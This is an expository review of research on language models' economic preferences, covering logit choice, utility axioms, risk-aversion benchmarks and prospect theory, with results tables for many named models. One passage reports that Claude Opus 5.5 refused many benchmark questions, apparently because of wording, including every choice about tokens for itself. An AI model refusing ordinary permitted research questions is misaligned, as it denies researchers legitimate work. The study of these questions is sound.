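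Correlations across a list that includes both a coffee mug and an asteroid impact can be high even when close alternatives shift a good deal. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave eight models 18 value dilemmas in their original language and in English. The probability of choosing a given answer moved by about 0.20 on average, and between two and six answers flipped. The study's main ordering, between Anthropic's Opus and Haiku models, stayed the same. Large differences seem to survive a change of wording that small ones do not, and an exchange rate between two countries may depend on small differences.

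Pooling a model's choices across both orders of the options removes the advantage of coming first, but it makes the model's preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a preference for X over Y adds 1 to the exponent of the logit formula, and a bias towards the first option adds 3 when X comes first and subtracts 3 when X comes second. The model then chooses X 98% of the time when X comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second, an average of 55%. Without the bias, it would choose X 73% of the time. A model that always answers "A" chooses X exactly 50% of the time, the same as one that is indifferent.

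### Reading the scores directly

For open models, researchers can avoid some of this by looking at the numbers from which a model draws its answer. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then picks token i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ)/Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly a logit model of choice. The result is the same as if the model added Gumbel noise, multiplied by τ, to every score and took the highest total. If the score for "A" is 1 above the score for "B", the model picks A over B 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% at a temperature of 0.5.

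Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but they can read an open language model's scores directly after running the prompt once. Any set of scores can be treated as utilities, including those of an untrained network, so doing this does not show that a model has stable preferences. The scores would also have to be consistent across different prompts.

Buchanan and Foster tested this on twelve models in June 2026, seven of them open, and chose only models that answer without reasoning first. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return, between 2% and 18%, and their standard deviation, between 10% and 55%. The model had to name its choice in a single token. For five proprietary models, whose scores are mostly hidden, the researchers estimated the probabilities mainly by asking the same question many times. They ran six tests, with a perfect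 result of 1 on each:

| Test | What it checks | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How much of the probability goes to the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | If two identical portfolios get equal probabilities | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | If the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | If a preference for A over B and B over C implies A over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
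| Continuity | If gradual changes to a portfolio lead through a point of indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest transitivity score, given as 0.957 in the main text but 0.857 in the table of results. Random answers would score about 0.5, so even Haiku does far better than chance.

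Two of the names in the table are misleading for readers who know the four axioms. One is completeness, which here measures how much probability the model gives to the offered answers, A and B. The larger Llama model scored 0.758 because it gave about a quarter of its probability to other tokens. A model that always answers A or B could still have preferential gaps, which violate the completeness axiom.

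*Utility Engineering* measures completeness by how confidently a model chooses. An agent that is indifferent between many outcomes would score badly on this measure, even though its preferences are complete.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives also differs from the independence axiom. It concerns the effect of adding a third option to the menu, whereas the axiom concerns mixing the same lottery into both options. Someone who gives the Allais answers violates the axiom but can still ignore irrelevant alternatives. A low score on this test is therefore evidence that the gap between two utilities depends on what else is on the menu, which is a problem for measuring that gap. It isn't evidence against expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

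Gemma 4 has the lowest index, 0.122, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even choice into a 94% preference. The smaller Llama model has the highest, 0.920, which corresponds to a shift from 50% to 54%. But weak preferences raise a model's index. An extra percentage point of expected return raised Gemma's score for an option by roughly 1.5, and Llama's by only 0.04. The third portfolio had roughly the same effect as 2 points of return on Gemma and 4 points on Llama, so Llama was arguably the less stable of the two.

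### Risk aversion and position

To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that the utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is

V = μ − b(μ² + σ²),

where b is positive for a risk-averse agent and μ and σ are in per cent. Every model had a positive b, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

Suppose portfolio A has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and portfolio B has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. B is better if b is below 0.0053, so the smaller Qwen model should prefer B and Ministral should prefer A. With their estimated sensitivities, Qwen would choose B about 63% of the time and Ministral would choose A about 61% of the time. An investor would therefore get different portfolios from the two models somewhat more than half the time.

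An option's position on the menu also affected its score. To separate this effect from the model's preference between the portfolios, Buchanan and Foster presented every pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two score gaps. In the earlier example with a preference of 1 and a bias of 3, this method recovers exactly 1, avoiding the distortion caused by averaging the choices.

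Dividing a model's estimated bias by its sensitivity expresses the bias in percentage points of expected return. The smaller Llama model favoured the first option by about 4.5 points. Gemma 4 slightly favoured the second, and the other five open models favoured the first by 1 to 4 points.

Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that position sometimes decides choices between different portfolios, although their main text says that it affects choices only when the two portfolios are identical, and so has no economic consequence. They showed the model each pair in both orders, and position decided the choice if the model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that required a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of comparisons between portfolios with equal estimated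 utility. This partly supports the pooling in *Utility Engineering*, since position decides choices mostly when the model has only a weak preference.

When Buchanan and Foster let four of the open models explain themselves before choosing, the bias grew in three and changed direction in the fourth. For the smaller Llama model, the value of coming first rose from about 4.5 points of return to about 14. Reasoning did help in *Sparks of Rationality*, and *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses the question from *Utility Engineering* in two versions, one allowing only a letter as the answer and one letting the model reason first.

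### What a good fit proves

Fitting a dataset well is no evidence for a model that could have fitted any data. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) propose a way to measure this flexibility. They generate artificial patterns of behaviour that satisfy a few basic economic conditions, fit the model to each pattern, and divide its average error by that of a crude baseline. The result, which they call restrictiveness, is near 0 for a model that can fit almost any pattern and near 1 for a model that usually does no better than the baseline.

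In one application, researchers predicted people's certainty equivalents for lotteries with two outcomes. A language model that predicted these directly was about as accurate as an AI agent that wrote and ran its own code, but the agent ruled out far fewer patterns. A version of prospect theory with only two parameters was nearly as accurate as either and ruled out far more patterns than both, so its accuracy is better evidence that it describes something real about people.

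The language models in that study predict human behaviour, but the same question applies to utilities fitted to a language model's own choices. *Utility Engineering* uses a version of Thurstone's model with two adjustable numbers for each outcome, or about 1,000 in all. In the example where an agent picks A over B and B over C 80% of the time, the logit model predicts that it will pick A over C 94% of the time. Thurstone's model with separate noise for each option allows any rate between 80% and 100%. It can fit a wide range of preference strengths, but it cannot fit a cycle. The very low rate of cycles in large models is therefore good evidence of a stable ranking, at least under that prompt.

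If a language model's choices contain few cycles, that is stronger evidence that they follow a ranking than that the ranking is the model's own. Many of the comparisons are easy, and a program that predicted which of two outcomes most people would prefer would also produce few cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios in which an action leads to a good or a bad result with given probabilities. For example, Bob either works for a promotion or doesn't, and then either gets promoted or burns out. If a model values actions for their results, the utility it assigns to each action should match the expected utility of the possible results. The match improved with model scale, but it stayed poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the improvement wasn't just due to a formula flexible enough to fit any probabilities.

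Buchanan and Foster's portfolio formula is more restrictive than Thurstone's model because it uses only two numbers to explain up to 680 pairs. For the open models, it explained 89% to 98% of the variation in scores. But the researchers had selected pairs with large and varied differences in return and risk, which make the two numbers easier to estimate. On randomly drawn pairs, the formula explained 48% to 71% of the variation, although the estimates of b barely changed.

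Buchanan and Foster also checked that their method finds a utility function when one exists. They fine-tuned one copy of the smaller Llama model to choose as if b were 0.0001 and another as if b were 0.0045. On pairs outside the training data, they recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their standard errors imply that neither does, though the misses are too small to matter much. Fine-tuning also made the model treat identical portfolios almost equally, which was one of the training objectives.

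Without such training, the recovered function may not hold when the layout changes. The original version of that Llama model had an estimated b of 0.0091, but when the researchers presented the same portfolios in a compact list instead of full sentences, the estimate fell to 0.00015, which is close to risk neutrality. Ministral's estimate fell from 0.011 to 0.004, a change nearly as large as the difference between the most and least risk-averse models in the study. Gemma 4's estimates were much steadier, at 0.0045, 0.0044 and 0.0050 under three wordings, so a function fitted under one wording would describe its attitude to risk under the others fairly well.

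## Do language models treat risk as expected utility theory says?

Expected utility theory allows any attitude to risk, so caution about one gamble is not evidence against it. The better test is whether a single utility function fits a model's choices across many gambles. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested nine recent language models and some older ones on a wide range of gambles with stated odds.

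Their basic test offers the model a choice between a fixed number of tokens and a gamble that gives 20 tokens with a 50% chance and otherwise nothing. The tokens are points in a game and have no stated use. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 in steps of one, and the model faces each choice 50 times. The researchers fit a logistic curve to how often the model takes the sure amount, and use the amount at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's certainty equivalent.

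The gamble has an expected value of 10, but a risk-neutral model typically scores about 9.5. It gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 11. At 10 the options are equally good, and models tend to take the sure amount, so the fitted curve puts the switch halfway between 9 and 10. A model that always gambled at 10 would score 10.5 without being more risk-seeking. The ladder of sure amounts also can't detect slight risk aversion. If utility is x^(1−γ), any γ from 0 to 0.13 fits the choices of a model that scores 9.5.

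In a comparison of fifteen OpenAI models, the average certainty equivalent of the full-size versions rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and about 9.49 for GPT-5.6. If the shape of the utility function explains GPT-4.1's caution, its γ was about 0.29. The smaller versions changed less steadily. The "mini" models rose from 7.23 to 10.02 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The paper calls 10.02 risk-seeking, although a risk-neutral model that picked at random when the options were equal would score 10. The "nano" models fell from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

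### How stable are the answers?

Mikaelson and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant changes to the prompt changed the certainty equivalent. They rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, for example with decimal probabilities, as a table or in the voice of a game-show host. In another 31 versions, they kept the original wording and added a different sentence each time, such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer." The results for four recent models, in tokens, were as follows.

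| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording and layout | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the two options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

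The first row is a standard deviation and the other rows are the largest differences between versions, so a bigger number means less stability. Opus 5 is clearly the least stable of the four, although the paper calls it the most stable in one sentence.

The zeros slightly overstate how stable the models' choices are. For changes in wording and added sentences, the table covers only the 80% of versions that differed least. A change in a model's true certainty equivalent from 9.1 to 9.9 would also appear as zero, because both values lie between the same two rungs.

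Most of the recent models switch from always gambling to always taking the sure amount within one rung, while Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often switch gradually. In a random utility model, an abrupt switch means the choice sensitivity κ is very high. Researchers can locate the point of indifference, but they can't infer the sizes of utility gaps from how often the model chooses each option, because at a given rung it almost always chooses the same one.

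### Higher stakes

A model that gives stable answers about 20 tokens may still treat larger sums differently. In a second test, models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value. The expected value ranged from $10 to $10 million, so the largest gamble paid $5 million or $15 million. The table shows roughly how much of the expected value each model would give up to avoid the gamble.

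| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | under 4% | under 4% |

Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why four models grow more cautious as the stakes rise and two don't. The four may be imitating people, who also become more risk-averse at higher stakes, or training may have taught them to be careful when more depends on the decision.

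These results rule out always maximising expected dollars, but not maximising expected utility with a curved utility function. At the two ends of the range, GPT-5.6 behaved much like someone with log utility and about $6 million of other wealth, who would give up almost nothing to avoid the $10 gamble and 8% to avoid the $10 million one.

Opus 5 is harder to explain with expected utility because it already gives up 5% at $10. Rabin's argument about small bets shows that someone with savings would need an absurdly curved utility function to do the same. An expected-utility account could assume that Opus has no money besides the prize, but γ would then have to rise from about 0.4 to about 1.1 as the stakes grow. Some utility functions allow this, but those with constant relative risk aversion do not.

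### Curved utility or unequal weights?

The benchmark uses only gambles with even odds, so it cannot reproduce the Allais choices, which depend on changing the probabilities. A cautious answer to one such gamble is consistent with either a curved utility function or a rank-dependent rule that values every token equally but gives the better outcome a weight below one half. Under the rank-dependent rule, GPT-4.1's score of 7.57 out of 20 corresponds to a weight of 0.38.

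Varying the distance between the prizes helps tell these explanations apart. Mikaelson and colleagues did this using sixteen gambles with no story attached and expected values from $4 to $200. GLM-5.2 valued an even chance of $3.40 or $4.60 at about $3.80, which requires a γ above 4. It valued an even chance of $0 or $8 at about $2.75, which requires only about 0.35. No single γ fits both answers, but both fit a rule that values every dollar equally and gives the better prize a weight of about one third.

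That rule fails at higher stakes, because the weight has to fall below one fifth when the expected value is $200. So GLM's answers fit neither of the two simplest formulas, though a more flexible one could describe them. The size of the gamble and the distance between the prizes made little difference to the answers of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both models switched at the first sure amount below the expected value.

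### Choosing for itself, a person or another AI

The token gamble came in three further versions. The model chose for itself, for a person whose preferences it had to estimate, or for another AI whose preferences it had to estimate. Five of the nine models distinguished between these cases:

| Model | Itself | A person | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
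| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

All five models were most cautious when choosing for a person, but the difference was not reliable for four of them, including GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 5. Kimi's certainty equivalent was 1.84 tokens lower for a person than for itself.

The prompt asks for an estimate of the person's preferences, so the middle column partly reflects what the model predicts about people. A risk-neutral assistant that predicts its user is risk-averse should accept fewer tokens on the user's behalf. GPT-5.6 answered 9.5 in every column, which may mean that it predicts people are risk-neutral about tokens, or that it ignores whose tokens they are.

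In the next round, more tokens for the model itself or another AI now meant more processor cores or stronger steering of future responses towards helpful behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10. Of the 42 usable comparisons with earlier answers, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards the sure amount.

Opus 5's certainty equivalent for itself fell by about half a token when the prize was processor cores and by about one token when the prize was steering. Gemini responded only to money for a person, with a fall of 0.67, and GPT-5.6 did not respond to any of the prizes. No model received any cores or steering, and the researchers take no position on whether the models treated the prizes as real.

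A lower certainty equivalent here need not mean a stronger dislike of risk. The prompts gave no exchange rate between tokens and cores. If the first few extra cores speed up a task a lot and later ones hardly help, taking fewer cores for certain can maximise expected speed. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to measure dislike of risk separately from the diminishing value of a good. Their strongest evidence of risk neutrality comes from models that maximise the expected amount of a good when each extra unit is unlikely to be worth more than the last.

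### Pensions, subways and autonomy

Thirteen further gambles were set in realistic stories. In six, the model decided something for people, such as which crop a drought-stricken region should plant or how to build a subway. In the other seven, the outcome affected an AI system, for example its energy supply or number of users. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most of these stories. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen, and GPT-5.6 and Gemini were strongly risk-averse in one, about a pension fund.

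The fund manager in that story chooses between a sure annual return for ten years and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. The two returns average 7%, so switching at 7% counts as risk-neutral in the benchmark. But someone who wants the highest expected wealth after ten years should gamble until the sure return reaches about 8%, because ten years at 12% multiplies the money by 3.11 and ten years at 2% by only 1.22. Someone with log utility of final wealth would switch at about 6.9%. Whether an answer is cautious therefore depends on whether we define the outcome as the annual return or the final wealth.

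In some answers, Opus 5 worked out these compound returns and still chose the safer fund. It argued that the teachers' pensions were fixed promises, that a shortfall would hurt people who could not recover from it, and that a surplus would help them much less than a shortfall would hurt them. This is an ordinary expected-utility argument with a curved utility function. Opus also cited the manager's legal duty to be prudent, which limits what the manager may choose rather than assigning a value to the outcome.

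The story about autonomy is a weaker test of risk aversion. Under one governance framework, an AI may make a fixed number of decisions out of 100 without human review. Under the other, the number is 80 or 10 with equal probability. GPT-5.6 and Gemini calculated an average of 45 and chose the second framework over a sure 34. Opus 5 chose a sure 14 over the second framework. It said that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its errors. If so, the number of independent decisions doesn't measure its utility, and the gap between 14 and 45 is not a risk premium.

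The researchers then compared each model's answers in these stories and the token games with its answers to the gambles without a story. Context had no significant effect on Sonnet 5's answers. GPT-5.6, Gemini and DeepSeek changed their answers only for the pension fund. Opus became more cautious in nine of the thirteen stories, and the change was largest when an AI's own autonomy, influence or resources were at stake. A test with plain gambles would therefore predict GPT-5.6's answers in most of the stories but would predict Opus's poorly.

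These comparisons exclude a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, because it refused so many questions. It refused every time it had to choose tokens for itself. In the autonomy story, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. This suggests that the wording triggered the refusals more than the decision did.

### Are newer models just calculating?

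Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they increasingly calculate each option's expected value and choose the option with the higher one. Rewording a question may change a judgement but not a calculation. In support of this, the older OpenAI models were closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning before answering, both of which make it easier to calculate and compare.

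But the ability to calculate cannot be the whole explanation. In the test with stakes up to $10 million, the prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so the models did not have to calculate it. Four of them still became more cautious as the stakes rose.

Older models could also calculate expected values. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and collected 13,538 answers in which a model passed up the option with the higher expected value. Two other language models classified the written reasoning. All the models except GPT-5.6, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers. Calculation errors explained at most 5% of these answers for every model outside the GLM family, where the share reached 11%.

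The main change was that the story mattered less in newer models' answers. Even among answers that followed the expected value, the share that never discussed the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The researchers therefore conclude that newer models are more inclined to act on a calculation that older models could already do. This explains the change better than improved arithmetic does, but it relies on written reasoning, which may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The trend is also uneven, since GLM-5.2 departs from the expected value more often than its predecessor did.

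Language models' answers can be stable without following expected value. When a story stated a consequence for falling below a threshold, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, the models were cautious, and rewording the prompt moved their certainty equivalents by only 1% to 6% of the distance between the two prizes. When a low result only meant less revenue or fewer trips, their answers were equally far from the expected value, but rewording moved them by 15% to 24%. In some stories, most of the movement came from adding an instruction to maximise the quantity in question.

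The researchers tentatively conclude that answers are stable when a situation leaves the model with one clear rule, whatever that rule is. In the threshold stories, the rule may even be expected utility. Suppose a bank fails if its reserves fall below $100 million, and it can have $110 million for certain or an even chance of $80 million or $200 million. The gamble has a higher expected value, $140 million. But if utility is 1 when the bank survives and 0 when it fails, the sure amount has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble 0.5.

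### The axioms with and without reasoning

Tak and colleagues tested the four axioms directly by asking models to answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". To test completeness, they asked each question with the options in both orders. They counted it as a failure if the model's answer changed with the order or the model refused to compare the options. To test transitivity, they asked about every pair among three options, including moral choices such as telling a lie to save a life.

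In the continuity test, models chose between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. The researchers raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and a model passed if it switched from the sure amount to the gamble only once. A model passed the independence test if its preference between two options did not reverse when the researchers mixed the same third outcome into both.

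Models that reasoned before answering did better across families and sizes. But the prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a model that follows this instruction and calculates correctly will pass those tests regardless of what it would otherwise prefer.

The published example for independence is also very easy. It compares a 67% chance of $30 with a 67% chance of $20, and both options otherwise pay $10. The first option pays at least as much whatever happens, so even an agent with Allais preferences would choose it. Passing this question is therefore no evidence against Allais preferences, although failing it would show confusion.

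Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before answering, chose almost exactly by expected value even without such an instruction. Its fitted utility curve was close to a straight line, and it weighted outcomes by nearly their stated probabilities. But when the prompt told it to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble had the higher expected value.

Qwen3-4B also strongly favoured a known 50% chance of winning over a draw from a mixture of unknown composition. This looks like the ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's urn, which subjective expected utility cannot explain. But if the model judged both chances to be 50%, it could choose the known one every time to break the tie. Slightly raising the prize on the unknown mixture would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that was only breaking a tie would switch, while an ambiguity-averse one might not.

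### Why portfolios can give a different answer

All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study were risk-averse, even though each prompt stated the expected returns. One likely reason is that the models had to answer in a single token, so they could not first write out a rule for weighing return against risk. The older OpenAI models in the token gamble were also more cautious when they had to answer immediately.

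The subject matter probably contributes too. Training data contains much advice about balancing risk and return in a portfolio, and only the pension fund story made GPT-5.6 and Gemini strongly risk-averse.

The two methods also differ in how much caution they can detect. In Buchanan and Foster's formula, the penalty for risk grows with the square of the standard deviation. Their estimates imply that a model would give up 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of return to avoid the pension gamble, which has a standard deviation of 5%. A ladder with half-point steps would miss most of that caution. The portfolios in their study had standard deviations of up to 55%. At 30%, the penalty is 36 times as large as at 5% and can easily change the choice.

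The caution they found is not extreme either. For small returns, their formula with b = 0.005 is almost the same as log utility, which has a γ of 1. An investor who cared only about the long-run growth of reinvested money would also choose with a γ of 1. The estimates of b correspond to a γ of between about 0.6 and 2.2.

### When the model must supply the probabilities

In most real decisions nobody states the odds, so a choice depends on the model's beliefs as well as its utilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, assumed that a model applies the logit rule to subjective expected utility, and estimated the choice sensitivity κ. Helzner set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1, because otherwise doubling every utility and halving κ would leave the choice probabilities unchanged.

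Even on this fixed scale, beliefs and utilities are hard to separate. In one of Helzner's tasks, a model chooses which insurance claim to send for investigation, and the outcome is how many of two investigators agree that the claim deserves it. Suppose a claim has an expected utility of 0.6. The model may believe there is a 60% chance that both will agree and a 40% chance that neither will. Or it may believe there is an 80% chance that exactly one will agree, a result it values at 0.75, and a 20% chance that neither will. Both descriptions predict the same choice between this claim and one with a different expected utility.

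Adding gambles with stated probabilities should help identify the utilities, because beliefs play no part in such gambles. In simulations, Helzner replaced 25 of 50 choices with them. This makes it possible in principle to identify the utilities, but it narrowed the uncertainty about them by less than 1%. Raising the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in κ by 27%.

Helzner then applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model chose among insurance claims and among Ellsberg-style urns at five temperatures, with about 300 choices at each temperature. The analysis supported an effect of temperature on κ in two of the four combinations of model and task, and was inconclusive in the other two.

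The data from these experiments could not identify the models' beliefs. Each task had only 30 claims or urns, which gives 29 independent differences in expected utility, while the formula for beliefs had 64 or 96 free parameters. More choices among the same items would not have helped. The models first wrote an assessment of each item and then chose between the assessments, so the estimate of κ covers both steps.

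The method assumes subjective expected utility, so a high κ would not show that the theory is the right description. A model that avoided urns of unknown composition, as people do in Ellsberg's experiment, would still receive a value of κ. Helzner therefore uses κ to compare conditions within one experiment, not as a general score of a model's rationality.

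## Does prospect theory describe language models?

Most of the gambles in the last section offered only gains, so they could not show how language models treat losses. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known account of how people treat losses. People judge gains and losses against a reference point, often what they have now, so the same final wealth can count as a gain or a loss depending on what they had before.

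Kahneman and Tversky showed this with pairs of choices such as this one. Suppose someone gives you $1,000, then offers you either $500 more or an even chance of $1,000 more. Most people take the $500. Now suppose someone gives you $2,000, but you must either hand back $500 or accept an even chance of handing back $1,000. Most people now gamble. Both times, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who maximized expected utility over final amounts would choose the same way both times.

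### The formulas

The value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^α if x ≥ 0, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α if x < 0.

With α below 1, each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from the reference point, in either direction. People are then cautious about gains but take risks to avoid losses, because losing $1,000 is less than twice as bad as losing $500. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. When Tversky and Kahneman fitted this formula to people's choices in 1992, the median estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, so losing $100 was 2.25 times as bad as winning $100 was good.

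The theory also replaces each probability p with a weight. The usual formula is

w(p) = p^δ/(p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

If δ = 1, the weight equals the probability. The 1992 median estimates of δ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With δ = 0.61, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.055, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 90% chance 0.71, so small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. Someone with these parameters would prefer a 1% chance of $1,000 to a sure $30, and would pay $20 to avoid a 1% risk of losing $1,000. The weights therefore offer another explanation, besides Friedman and Savage's utility curve, for why the same people gamble and buy insurance.

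Now take an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. The weights are 0.42 for the gain and 0.45 for the loss, so the bet is worth

0.42 × 150^0.88 − 0.45 × 2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ 34.5 − 58.3 ≈ −24.

A typical person refuses, although the bet has an expected value of $25. With λ = 1 and everything else unchanged, the bet is worth about +8.6 and the person accepts. The refusal therefore comes from loss aversion, and any λ above about 1.33 produces it.

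The 1979 version weighted each outcome by its own probability, which could rank the worse of two lotteries higher. Suppose lottery A pays $100 with a 20% chance, and lottery B pays $100 with a 10% chance and $99 with another 10% chance. B is worse. But with δ = 0.61, a 20% chance has a weight of 0.26, while two separate 10% chances have weights of 0.19 each, so the 1979 formula values B at about 21 and A at 15.

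Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 cumulative version removes this problem by applying w to the chance of winning at least a given amount, as the rank-dependent rules do. In lottery B, the $100 keeps its weight of 0.19, but the $99 gets only 0.07, the difference between 0.26 and 0.19. The total weight is the same for both lotteries, and A gets a slightly higher value. For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome instead of the best.

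### Do models take more risks when they are behind?

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models stories in which they had to choose a strategy. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each story offered 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points, so all three options had the same expected value. In one version of each story the points were new gains, and in the other they prevented or reversed a loss. Each model answered each version 25 times.

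| Story | Chose the safe option, gain version | Chose the safe option, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Company merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

Prospect theory predicts a lower figure in the loss version, and the first four rows match that prediction. The career story had the opposite effect in all five models. Across the 35 combinations of model and story, 14 showed a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction, 8 showed a significant effect in the opposite direction and 13 showed no significant effect. Payne concludes that the models have learned human habits of judgement from language, and that the type of story determines which habit appears.

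The championship game had by far the largest effect, but expected utility also explains it, without any loss aversion. In the gain version, the score is level with two minutes left. A coach who cares only about winning should take the certain half-point lead, since the alternatives have a 50% or 75% chance of leaving the score level. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, so half a point is useless and the same coach should gamble. GPT-4o chose the all-out attack in one such case because it was the only option that might start a comeback.

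The political stories have a similar problem, because Payne's two versions often describe different situations, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's pair of choices differs only in wording. When o3 chose to match the other state's forces in the loss version of one dispute, its stated reason was that a settlement would reward the incursion and invite more. That reason for taking a risk does not depend on how the leader feels about losses.

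The equal expected values also mean that a very weak preference could produce a very large effect. A model that chose by expected value and used the story only to break ties could still switch completely between the two versions. Payne did not estimate λ, so the percentages do not show how much expected value a model would give up to avoid a loss.

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same problem in mathematical notation, without a story. In 396 of 400 cases they answered that all three options were equally good, whether the starting point was at or below the reference point. Payne takes this as evidence that the framing effects come from the language of the stories. But the prompt defined the value of a change Δ as V(Δ) = Δ, and the task was to find the action with the highest expected value of V. These instructions require risk neutrality, so even a model with strong loss aversion could have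 given the same answer by following them. In another version that required a single choice, both models chose the guaranteed half point in every usable answer.

### Estimating the parameters

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, estimated α, λ and δ for seven models. They used 35 pairs of lotteries from an experiment that economists had designed to measure these parameters in people, and asked about each pair 256 times. They counted the theory as describing a model only if the average gap between predicted and actual choice frequencies was at most 0.20 and McFadden's R² was at least 0.10. This R² is 0 if the formula predicts choices no better than a coin toss and 1 if it predicts every choice with certainty.

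| | λ | α | δ | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (original experiment) | 2.630 | 0.670 | 0.685 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.585 | 0.753 | 0.092 | 0.332 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.577 | 0.132 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.010 | 0.429 | 3.645 | 0.116 | 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.909 | 0.503 | 0.896 | 0.067 | 0.257 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.213 | 0.598 | 0.867 | 0.225 | 0.161 |
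| GPT-5-Mini | 4.000 | 0.447 | 2.888 | 0.206 | 0.115 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.499 | 0.495 | 0.814 | 0.225 | 0.134 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed both tests. The other five models passed, but a model can pass without making humanlike choices. Based on its estimates, GPT-5-Mini would give a 10% chance a weight of about 0.001, whereas people in the original experiment gave it about 0.17. Its λ of exactly 4.000 is probably the upper limit of the search, and 0.010 seems to be the lower limit.

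The low R² values are weaker evidence against prospect theory than they seem, because R² also falls when a model chooses inconsistently. If a model took the safer lottery exactly 70% of the time in every pair, a formula that predicted that frequency perfectly would have an R² of only 0.12. This may explain the low R² for Qwen2.5-7B, since the formula's predictions of its choice frequencies were off by less than five percentage points on average.

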